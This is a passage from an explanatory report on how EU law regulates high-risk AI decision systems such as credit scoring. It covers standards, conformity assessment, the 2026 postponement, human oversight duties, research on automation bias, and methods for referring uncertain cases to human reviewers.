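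In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC introduced a faster procedure. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if the public enquiry on a draft goes well, they can skip the final vote and address the comments in the next version. A smaller group would also finish the most delayed drafts. CMS reports that several members of the technical committee thought this could undermine consensus. Their concern has some merit, because a published standard has legal effects even if known objections won't be addressed until the next version.

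The Luxembourg quality portal Portail Qualité lists the main drafts, and the European Parliament's timeline confirms that only one standard was finished by October 2026:

| Subject | Standard | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published and in the Official Journal |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | In development |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | In development |
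| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Managing bias | prEN 18283 | In development |
| Quality of data sets | prEN 18284 | In development |

The finished standard gained its legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to the tracking site Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's importance by declaring that it "changes everything". The standard supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires a provider to have an organised system of procedures and responsibilities for meeting its other duties. It can help a company make sure that somebody tests the model and files the results, but not decide whether a 12% refusal rate among good payers is acceptable. It is also of limited use to a bank, because the Act lets financial institutions meet most of Article 17 by following the governance rules they already have.

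The remaining standards may not include many numbers either. The suite is meant to work across sectors, so the drafts will probably cover how to choose and justify a measure but let providers set the limit. That would still be an improvement, because a lender would find a 30% limit harder to defend if it had to explain the choice than if it only had to record it.

### Who checks the provider?

Before releasing a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment. The provider of a credit model does this itself. It checks its quality management system, examines its technical documentation and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match the documents. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the system. Providers of the Annex III systems that screen job applicants, mark exams or assess benefit claims follow the same procedure.

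Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems may need assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out assessments. These systems identify people remotely, sort them by sensitive traits or infer their emotions. Their providers can choose to assess their own systems if they have followed harmonised standards that cover the requirements, but those standards don't exist yet, so this option isn't currently available.

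For AI in regulated products, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the relevant product law, which often involves an outside body. The Digital Omnibus on AI clarifies that adding AI does not in itself make an outside assessment compulsory. If the product law lets a manufacturer check its own product when it follows harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still do so, provided it has also followed standards or official specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements.

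A provider has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

Self-assessment is cheap and avoids a queue for scarce assessors, but the lender chooses the threshold, runs the test and certifies its own work. The main outside control comes later, when an authority can demand the documents and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (for a large company, whichever is higher). Equality bodies can also obtain the documents, although the Digital Omnibus on AI requires them to send requests under the Act to the market surveillance authority, which enforces it, rather than to the company. A refused applicant has no right to the documents, so her best chance of learning about a disadvantage to her whole group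 may be to persuade one of these bodies to investigate.

### The postponement

The European Parliament and the Council approved the Digital Omnibus on AI in June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the high-risk duties would have begun for Annex III uses. It moved the dates as follows:

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as credit and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
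| AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the preamble, the exemption for systems already in use covers a whole type and model. If a software firm supplies one copy of its credit model in November 2027, it can go on selling the same model without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, regardless of this exemption.

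Lawmakers justified the delay by saying that the standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment were all late, which would have made compliance more expensive than expected. Companies would have had to design their own methods and perhaps redo the work when the standards appeared. The Commission added to the problem by missing its February 2026 deadline for the classification guidelines. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 EU-based businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause.

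These reasons are stronger for some systems than for others. If face recognition software needs an outside assessment, its provider can't get one until an assessor is ready. The lender doesn't have this problem because it checks its own model. It also doesn't need a European standard to keep logs, sign test reports or write down a limit before testing. Lawmakers could have started those duties on time and postponed only the ones that depend on missing institutions, though companies would then have faced two sets of dates.

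The delay also disadvantages the people these systems assess. Over the extra sixteen months, the lender handles about 67,000 applications and, at the error rates in the earlier example, refuses about 6,000 people who would have repaid. The Act sets no maximum error rate, so nobody can say how many of them it would have helped. But the lender has less reason to look for those mistakes during the delay, and any model it introduces before December 2027 may stay exempt for years. The GDPR and equality law still apply, but neither requires a provider to test its model against thresholds set in advance.

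The Commission first proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, according to a document from the Austrian Parliament. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* (2026) explains that the European Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date, and delays to the standards no longer postpone the law automatically. But if the standards on risk management and accuracy are still missing in December 2027, providers will have to comply without them or lawmakers will have to move the date again.

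## What does EU law require of the people who oversee the system?

Tests before release miss some faults, so the AI Act also requires that people can watch a high-risk system in use and step in. The provider has to make this possible, and the deployer has to find and prepare the people who will do it. The GDPR has a separate rule on human intervention, and a 2024 directive adds stricter rules for companies that manage workers through an app.

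### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act covers the design of the system. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must build the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The people in charge of oversight must have five abilities:

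| Ability | What it could mean for the hypothetical lender's officer |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions | She knows that the test data included few self-employed people, and can see if their refusal rate jumps. |
| Stay aware of automation bias | She has practised on cases that the model got wrong. |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 24% means that about 24 in 100 such applicants would default. |
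| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can approve someone whom the model scored above the 20% threshold. |
| Interrupt the system so that it stops safely | She can switch the model off and send waiting applications to her colleagues. |

Article 14 requires the provider to enable people to do these things "as appropriate and proportionate". It doesn't require anyone to look at every application. Overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, but the article doesn't require them to resist it, and awareness may not be enough to prevent it.

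Article 14 lets the provider build oversight measures into the system, describe measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a firm that sells a credit model could make the software flag applications unlike any in the training data, and instruct lenders to have an officer check them. Writing an instruction is cheaper than building a feature, but the design itself must still allow effective oversight. A firm would be unlikely to comply if it sold software that nobody can override and only instructed lenders to use it carefully.

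### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose each checker confirms one in ten false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in 100. If the second checker sees the first one's answer and tends to agree with it, or if both misread the same blurred image, the rate could stay close to one in ten. The word "separately" should at least rule out a second checker who countersigns without checking.

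The exception is wide because it lets EU or national lawmakers drop the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the rule disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry. When police search recorded footage, the AI Act still bars them from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output. To use the system to search for a particular suspect, they also generally need authorisation from a judge or a similar authority, within 48 hours at the latest.

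### What the deployer must add

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It may otherwise organise the work as it likes, provided it follows the provider's instructions. For example, a lender breaks Article 26 if it forbids its officers to use the override function in a credit model, whereas the software firm that provides the model breaks Article 14 if the model has no such function.

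The deployer must also monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority. A bank can meet the general monitoring duty by following the governance rules it is already subject to under financial law. Deployers must tell people when a system on the Annex III list makes or assists decisions about them, and employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Like the provider's duties, these apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* page.

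Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, this duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses a high-risk system for credit assessment or for life and health insurance. The lender must therefore do an assessment. A private company that uses software to reject job applicants generally doesn't have to, although being refused a job can harm someone as much as being refused a loan.

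The assessment must describe how the lender will use the model and how often, which groups it may affect, what harm it could do them, how officers will oversee it, and what the lender will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. The lender sends the results to the market surveillance authority and updates the assessment when something changes. Under Article 27, the lender doesn't need the authority's approval to use the model, so the article's practical effect depends on whether anyone reads the assessment and follows it up. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum for the public sector, and that national authorities may scrutinise systems more rigorously.

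### Overseeing a system is different from deciding a case

Human oversight under the AI Act concerns how a provider builds a system and how a deployer monitors it, while human intervention under the GDPR concerns a decision about one person, before or after the lender makes it.

The lender could comply with the AI Act but violate the GDPR. Suppose trained staff watch refusal rates on a dashboard, understand the model's limits, and can reverse any decision or stop the system, but the software sends out 7,500 refusals a year before anyone has looked at them. This arguably meets Article 14, because the staff have all five abilities. But the refusals are solely automated, so they are unlawful unless one of the GDPR's exceptions applies. Even then, a lender that relies on a contract or consent must offer a review on request.

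The lender could also review every refusal and still fail to oversee its system. Suppose an officer spends 20 minutes on every application that the model would refuse, reads the payslips and often approves the loan. The refusals are then not solely automated, so Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply. But nobody has told the officers which groups the model handles badly, nobody compares refusal rates, and nobody can switch the model off. An update then raises the scores of self-employed applicants, who make up a tenth of the total, and the lender's refusal rate for them rises from 15% to 21%. That is about six extra refusals a week, or three for each of two officers, and every file might look reasonable on its own. Four weeks of figures added together would show about 80 refusals instead of 58, far more than chance would explain.

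### Stricter rules for platform work

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 regulates the software that assigns their tasks, sets their pay and judges their performance. It combines oversight of the system with a say over individual decisions:

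- Platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. The staff who do this need the authority to override decisions, and the directive protects them from dismissal for doing their job.
- Workers can ask for an explanation and a human review of significant decisions, and the platform must reply to a request for review within two weeks.
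- Only a human being may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account.

The rule on accounts goes further than the GDPR, because it has no exception for contracts or consent. A platform accused of suspending drivers automatically, as Uber was, could no longer argue that automation was necessary. If software detects a probable fraud at night, the platform must either have someone on duty who can block the account or let the driver continue until the office opens. This burden seems reasonable, because a large platform can afford a night shift and a wrongly suspended driver loses income at once.

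The directive is less clear about how much work the human has to do. A platform might have a clerk approve every suspension without reading it, but courts would have as much reason to reject symbolic review under the directive as under the GDPR.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026) reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that only four had done so on time. Simet and Bacciarelli had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia on 1 December. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) lists with them in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. About half of the other countries were debating legislation. Eight, including Germany, had not published a draft, although Germany's upper house had urged the government to present one in time, according to Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) in *Employees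 without Employers*. The Czech Republic expects key provisions of its law to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Szabová (2026) in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*.

The Court of Justice can fine countries that miss such deadlines. Simet and Bacciarelli mention that it fined Germany €34 million in 2025 over a late law on whistle-blowers. Until a country writes the directive into its own law, drivers there generally can't enforce it against a private platform and have to rely on the GDPR and existing national law.

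### How regulators would organise the work

The AI Act requires that overseers have authority and support, but it doesn't specify how many cases one person can handle or what should be on the screen. Several regulators have tried to fill these gaps with non-binding guidance. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, published a report in September 2025 and a checklist for those institutions in May 2026. The Dutch Data Protection Authority, or Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, finished a tool on human intervention in July 2025. Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025), wrote a guide to Article 14 for companies to use until the European standard on oversight is ready.

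The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. Overseers need a way to intervene, the information to judge a decision, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. The last condition can fail if the lender pays its officers a bonus for keeping defaults low, because they then have a reason to refuse any doubtful applicant, regardless of what the system shows them.

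None of the regulators sets a minimum number of minutes per case. The consultation draft of the Dutch tool, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), says there is no ideal time because it depends on the context. It recommends measuring how long reviewers need before the system goes live, and warns against daily targets. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* proposes a maximum workload for each shift. At 20 minutes per file, the lender's officer can review 21 files in a seven-hour day. If 40 arrive and the maximum is 21, 19 applicants wait until the next day. Without a maximum, she will probably try to review all 40, giving each about ten minutes.

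An officer may be allowed to override the system on paper but not in practice. The EDPS and the Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, both describe Poland's public employment service, which used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers could change the category, but a trainer warned them not to "because the Ministry will check it", and they rarely changed it. The EDPS checklist therefore calls for job descriptions to include the power to override, and for staff to be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. The Dutch authority adds that reviewers should not be punished for an honest mistake, though the organisation should still check the quality of their work.

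Regulators want reviewers to see enough information to disagree, but not so much that they stop reading. A score of 24% in red suggests a bad applicant before the officer has opened the file. The Dutch draft recommends neutral colours and numbers with context, such as the threshold and the factors behind the score. It also recommends that reviewers be able to consider facts the algorithm lacks. The EDPS recommends confidence scores and plain-language reasons, but its report cautions that explanations can make people trust a wrong answer more. As one remedy, both the EDPS report and the Dutch draft suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the system's output. This adds little work at a lender, where the officer has to read the file anyway.

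The regulators agree that staff training should cover the mistakes the system actually makes. Under the Dutch draft, staff would learn how often the algorithm errs and which groups it flags more often, and trainers would not present it as better than people. The EDPS checklist also recommends reconsidering the oversight procedure whenever the system changes, since an update can make earlier training obsolete.

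AESIA, the Dutch draft and the EDPS differ on when to plant errors to test whether reviewers notice them. AESIA would have providers include a "forced error" mode only in test environments, because an error planted in live use could become a real one. The Dutch draft suggests repeating such exercises after the system has gone live, and the EDPS would allow this where it does no harm to individuals. The lender could avoid the risk AESIA identifies by adding invented applicants to the officers' normal queue, so that a missed error affects nobody. It would need many of them to measure detection rates precisely. An officer who catches 14 out of 20 planted errors has an estimated detection rate of 70%, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. With 100 planted errors, the margin falls to 9 points.

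AESIA and the EDPS recommend closer human checking of individual decisions than the AI Act requires. AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, and is wary of letting people only reverse decisions later. The EDPS checklist includes independent review by more than one person for any decision with legal effects, whereas Article 14 requires a second person only for biometric matches. A second reviewer for the lender's refusals would double the work from 2,500 to 5,000 hours a year.

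All the regulators want records of what reviewers do. AESIA recommends logging the action the system proposed and the one the person took, although the Act doesn't expressly require this for a credit model. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the final Dutch tool includes override rates among the measures to monitor. The EDPS also recommends that organisations audit a sample of favourable and unfavourable decisions, and gives 10% as an example. At that rate, the lender would audit 5,000 files a year, which is roughly one full-time job at 20 minutes per file.

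Recording overrides can discourage officers from making them, as it did in Poland. It may help if the lender asks officers for a short reason for every decision, so that disagreeing with the model takes no more effort than agreeing.

An override rate is also hard to interpret by itself. Suppose officers approve 50 of the 150 applicants whom the model would have refused. They may have corrected the model's mistakes or been too generous. If the model gave those 50 an average default risk of 25%, it predicted 12 or 13 defaults among them. If only five default, the officers probably had information that the model lacked. But the lender should also worry if a third of the model's refusals need correcting. The EDPS advises against putting a system into use if it depends on frequent human intervention to work properly.

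## Does human review catch the system's errors?

Human review can add errors as well as remove them, because a reviewer can overturn correct decisions. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 wrong. A reviewer checks them all, corrects 40% of the wrong ones and overturns 5% of the right ones. She removes 200 errors but adds 475 (5% of 9,500), so the total rises from 500 to 775.

The reviewer reduces errors only if she overturns fewer than 200 of the 9,500 right decisions, or about 2.1%. In general, if the system gets a share e of decisions wrong and the reviewer corrects a share k of those, she must overturn less than k × e / (1 − e) of the right ones. The same reviewer becomes less useful as the system improves, because this limit falls. When only 1% of the system's decisions are wrong, the limit is 0.4%.

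This example treats every error as equally bad and has the reviewer check every decision. The hypothetical lender can do better by reviewing only refusals. Of its 150 refusals per 1,000 applications, 90 are mistaken. The same reviewer would approve 36 of those 90 good customers and wrongly approve three of the other 60 applicants. If a good loan earns €1,000 and a bad one loses €4,000, the lender gains €24,000 per 1,000 applications, or €1.2 million a year on 50,000 applications, for 2,500 hours of review. These figures assume that officers can spot 40% of the mistaken refusals, which the lender would need evidence to show.

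### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. But people can also be too reluctant to take a machine's advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had done sums for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked people who had done more sums or repaid more.

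Some of the professionals chose without help. Others had advice from either a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality or a "fair" AI that did not. The researchers told them which AI they had, and the screen showed a grade for each characteristic, so anyone using the generic AI could see that it marked women down. The table gives the average amount repaid on a loan of 100 units and the average number of sums.

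| | Chose without AI | Chose with AI | Would have got by following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, generic AI | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Lending, fair AI | 109.1 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Hiring, generic AI | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Hiring, fair AI | 59.1 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

The AI's advice did not improve people's choices, because they mostly ignored it. Even when the AI recommended one applicant as strongly as possible, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Without the AI, they did no better than chance. The last column probably makes the AI look better than it is, because the researchers trained it on these same applicants and kept no separate test set.

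The professionals ignored most of the advice, but its bias still influenced them. They followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, and with the generic AI they chose fewer Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues report the effect on gender inconsistently. In their summary, they write that the generic AI introduced a bias against women, but in their detailed results, they write that it reduced an existing preference for women. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices equally with and without AI. In the conference version, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. That fits the 55%, but the effect on Italians shows that people who distrust a system can still adopt some of its bias.

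An experiment at the University of Washington, however, suggests that reviewers can follow a system's bias rather than correct it. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased advice. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. *BiasLab* (2026), summarising what appears to be the same experiment, reports that people chose the AI's favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, but chose equally across groups without AI.

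Differences between the experiments' designs may explain much of the gap between 55% and 90%. When candidates are equally qualified, a participant has no reason to reject the advice, and following it takes no effort. The applicants in the European experiment differed in age, income and education, and the professionals had views on all of these. Reviewers are probably most likely to accept a biased recommendation in close cases, where they will also find the bias hardest to notice afterwards.

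### How often experts give way

Several experiments record people's own answers first and then count how often wrong advice changes them. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times. The switch corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times (about 7% of all assessments), so on balance the advice made their answers slightly worse. This result depends on how often the AI was wrong, and a more accurate AI might have helped the same experts.

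*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. People switched to wrong advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. Algorithm aversion was far more common, at about 45% in both samples. A policy aimed only at excessive trust would leave most of this aversion unaddressed.

Laboratory results may also overstate automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine studies used online workers, who earn more by working fast, and gave them unfamiliar tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field. When studies of experts doing realistic tasks did find bias,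 it was much weaker.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced reviewers. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They corrected fewer wrong labels when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI.

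### A result in favour of review

Reviewers do well in some tasks. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces that commercial software had scored as similar. Each volunteer judged nine pairs of different people and three pairs of the same person. The volunteers recognised between 79% and 91% of the false matches, depending on how strict the software's matching setting was.

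Reviewers were much worse at accepting true matches, confirming only 67% and rejecting or being unsure about the rest. Suppose 500 of 10,000 matches are false, all of the hardest kind, and reviewers perform at these rates. They would catch 395 false matches but fail to confirm about 3,135 true ones, roughly eight for every false match caught.

The eight extra checks could still be worthwhile if a rejected traveller only has to show another document, while a false match could let in an impostor. The 67% may also be too pessimistic, because the researchers chose true matches with low similarity scores, and showing three times as many different pairs as same pairs may have pushed people towards answering "different". However, the volunteers never saw the software's decision, whereas real reviewers usually do and may defer to it.

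The share of false matches that reviewers missed rose from 8.5% to 21% at stricter settings, because the only false matches left were between people who look very alike. Stricter settings also produce far fewer false matches, so reviewers miss fewer in total, although Edakoth and colleagues present the rising share as a growing risk. In a million comparisons between different people, the loosest setting would produce about 1,000 false matches, of which reviewers would miss about 90. A setting a hundred times stricter would produce about ten, of which they would miss about two. Reviewers' error rates also varied nearly twofold between four programs of similar accuracy, so a buyer who plans to rely on human review should test the software and the reviewers together.

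### Green's case against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that a person keep discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Drawing on evidence of this kind, he finds that all three approaches assume an ability to oversee algorithms that people mostly lack.

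Discretion often makes matters worse. American judges who see a risk score frequently override recommendations to release defendants, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score. London police believed matches from live face recognition at three times the rate at which the matches were right. Explanations do not reliably help either, and training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Green thinks the task itself is the problem. An agency buys a system because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes. (Larus and colleagues made a similar point about pilots who mostly monitor.)

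His other objection is that a reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable. Detroit police arrested a man because of a face recognition match that was plainly wrong. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the officers, although the chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Edakoth's figures suggest that a careful reviewer could have done little. Out of 100 matches, 96 would be false. A reviewer who caught 79% of those and accepted 67% of the four true ones would approve about 20 false matches and three true ones, so nearly nine in ten of her approvals would be wrong. The people who chose to use the system would be more responsible for those errors than she would.

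Green finds the same evasion in a Wisconsin court ruling on COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending. The court let judges consult the score, but it upheld a sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Judges have no reason to consult the score if it may not change any sentence.

Green would keep human oversight but require an agency to justify a system in writing before using it. The agency would have to show that using the system is acceptable at all, that the system is accurate and open to scrutiny, and that experiments support the proposed form of oversight. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the system without approval. Where a decision needs little discretion and the system is trustworthy, Green would let the system decide mostly alone, because too much human involvement could make the decisions worse.

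### Could an organisation prove that its oversight works?

A basic test of the kind Green requires need not be expensive. The lender can give officers past applications whose outcomes it knows, show them the model's answers, and count how many wrong answers they correct and how many right ones they overturn. Suppose the model is wrong 5% of the time, and officers correct 40% of its wrong answers and overturn 1% of its right ones. About 2,100 past cases would give the lender an 80% chance of detecting the resulting improvement in accuracy at the usual 95% confidence level. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them would take 700 hours, less than half a year's work for one full-time employee.

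The test would be imperfect, because the lender knows outcomes only for people it lent to, and officers who know they are in a trial may try harder than usual. The lender would still learn far more from it than from a job description that gives officers the power to override the system.

Defenders of oversight accept much of the evidence but argue for setting conditions on human review. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, treats the reviewer and the software as parts of one decision process, both of which need testing. She recommends that organisations set standards for reviewers' skills and performance, check them continuously, and include them in the risk assessments that data protection law already requires. She agrees that without such checks, oversight may fail to protect people and could even harm them. *Data Governance for Generative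 and Agentic AI* (2026) sets conditions much like the regulators', such as practice on cases that the system got wrong and no career penalty for overriding it.

These conditions answer part of Green's case. He acknowledges a study of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors, so human review does not always fail. The conditions do less to stop reviewers being blamed for the system's errors, since a well-trained reviewer makes an even more convincing scapegoat. The main disagreement is over timing. Levitina would check reviewers while the system is running, and Green wants proof that review works before the system is launched. An organisation could do both, and probably should, because a trial before launch cannot show how attentive reviewers will be two years later.

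Human review can also be valuable because an officer can listen to an applicant and act on facts the model lacks, a benefit that error counts capture poorly. This is a reason to concentrate officers' time on cases where such facts could change the decision.

### Referring the uncertain cases

Baeza-Yates and Matthews recommend that a person step in when a system's confidence is low. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow published a rule for how low it has to be. The rule assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong decision and a loss of c to a referral. If the model gives its most likely answer a probability p, deciding automatically has an expected loss of 1 − p. Referral has the smaller loss when 1 − p is more than c, so the organisation should refer the case when p is below 1 − c.

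With c = 0.1, the limit is 0.9. If the model gives an applicant a 95% probability of repaying, deciding automatically costs 0.05 on average, so the lender automates the decision. If the probability is only 82%, deciding automatically costs 0.18 on average, so the lender should send the application to an officer, which costs 0.1.

The referral cost, c, has to include the officer's own mistakes. If her time costs 0.02, a wrong decision costs 1, and she gets 8% of the referred cases wrong, then c is 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.1. A lender that counted only her time would refer far too many cases.

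The two kinds of error also rarely cost the same. The lender loses €4,000 on a bad loan but only €1,000 in profit by refusing a good customer. Suppose a referral costs it €400 on average, mostly through officers' mistakes:

| Risk of default | Expected cost of accepting | Expected cost of refusing | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €200 | €950 | Accept |
| 18% | €720 | €820 | Refer |
| 40% | €1,600 | €600 | Refer |
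| 70% | €2,800 | €300 | Refuse |

If the lender counts only its own costs, it should refer everyone between 10% and 60%. If it also counted the harm to wrongly refused applicants, it would refer more of the people whom the model would turn down.

Referral can make review by the person described at the beginning of this section useful. Suppose the 2,000 least certain of the 10,000 decisions contain 260 of the 500 errors. If she reviews only those, she corrects 104 errors and adds 87, leaving 483. That is only 17 fewer than with no review, but reviewing all 10,000 decisions would leave 775 and take five times the work. She can also now overturn up to about 6% of the right decisions she reviews before she adds more errors than she corrects.

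The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will pass difficult cases to a person, because it may register high uncertainty and continue anyway unless its designers have built in a way to stop.

### Why the confidence score has to be calibrated

Chow's rule compares the model's score with a fixed limit, so it works only if the score is accurate. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence scores to 1,000 decisions but gets only 80% of them right. Under the rule, the model decides all of them and makes 200 errors. If each referral counts as a tenth of an error, referring them all would have been equivalent to 100 errors. A model whose scores are too low refers cases to officers that it would have got right.

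Developers can often correct this without retraining. One method, temperature scaling, divides the total z in the logistic formula by a constant before converting it into a probability. Developers find the constant using held-out cases. For example, a score of 95% corresponds to z = 2.94. Dividing by 2.12 gives 1.39, which converts to 80%. The correction changes the probabilities but keeps the cases in the same order.

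Scores can also be right on average but wrong for a particular group. Suppose 900 of those 1,000 decisions concern employees, and the model gets 873 (97%) right. The other 100 concern self-employed people, and it gets 77 right. The total is 950 out of 1,000, as claimed. But with c = 0.1 the lender should refer all the self-employed applicants, and an overall calibration check would not show that.

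### Errors the model is sure about

Even a perfectly calibrated model makes mistakes that no reviewer sees. In the example above, the model makes 8,000 decisions without review, at an average confidence of 97%. About 3% of these, or 240, will be wrong, which is nearly half of all the errors.

Unusual inputs can cause worse failures. Suppose a clerk enters an income of €31,000 in cents, so that the lender's model receives €3.1 million. In the three-input formula used earlier for explanations, higher income always lowers the risk, so the model approves the loan with near certainty, and Chow's rule would not refer the case for human review. A separate check for inputs outside the normal range would catch this error, but it would miss unusual cases whose inputs fall within that range.

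Reviewing some cases the system did not flag only partly solves the problem of missed errors. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of food benefits in the United States, comparing review of AI-flagged cases alone with a combination of AI-flagged and ordinary review. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target with AI-flagged review alone and 25 with the combination. When it flagged all of them, the numbers were 21 and 27. A gap remained because the AI could not detect some types of error. These results come from the simulation's assumptions, not from real payments, but the same limitation applies to flagging systems generally.

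### Conformal prediction and learned deferral

Conformal prediction replaces the model's stated confidence with its record on known cases. The lender takes 999 past loans that it did not use for training and, for each one, computes 1 minus the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. It sorts these numbers and, for 95% coverage, takes the 950th smallest as the threshold q. In this example, q is 0.7.

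For a new applicant, the lender lists every outcome that the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q, which is 0.3 here. If the model puts the risk of default at 12%, the list contains only "repay", and the lender can decide automatically. At 45%, the list contains both outcomes, so an officer takes over. If new applicants resemble the 999, the list will include the true outcome at least 95% of the time. This holds even for a badly calibrated model, because overconfident mistakes raise q and send more cases to officers.

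The 95% guarantee is an average over all applicants, so it may not hold for a particular group. If one in ten applicants defaults, the permitted 5% of misses could all be defaulters, and the list would then be wrong for half of them. The lender can compute a separate q for defaulters, or for the self-employed, if it has enough of them. The guarantee may also not hold for the cases the model decides alone. If the model decides 80% of cases and all the misses fall there, its error rate on them is 6.25%. The guarantee no longer holds when the economy changes and new applicants stop resembling the old ones.

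Learned deferral refers a case to an officer when the officer is likely to do better than the model on that case. Suppose the model is 85% sure about two applicants. One has irregular income that payslips usually explain, and officers get 95% of such cases right. The other has a thin credit history, and officers get only 70% of those cases right. Chow's rule with a fixed c sends both to an officer. With learned deferral, the lender trains a second model on past cases for which it knows the first model's answer, the officer's answer and the true outcome. It then refers only the applicant with irregular income.

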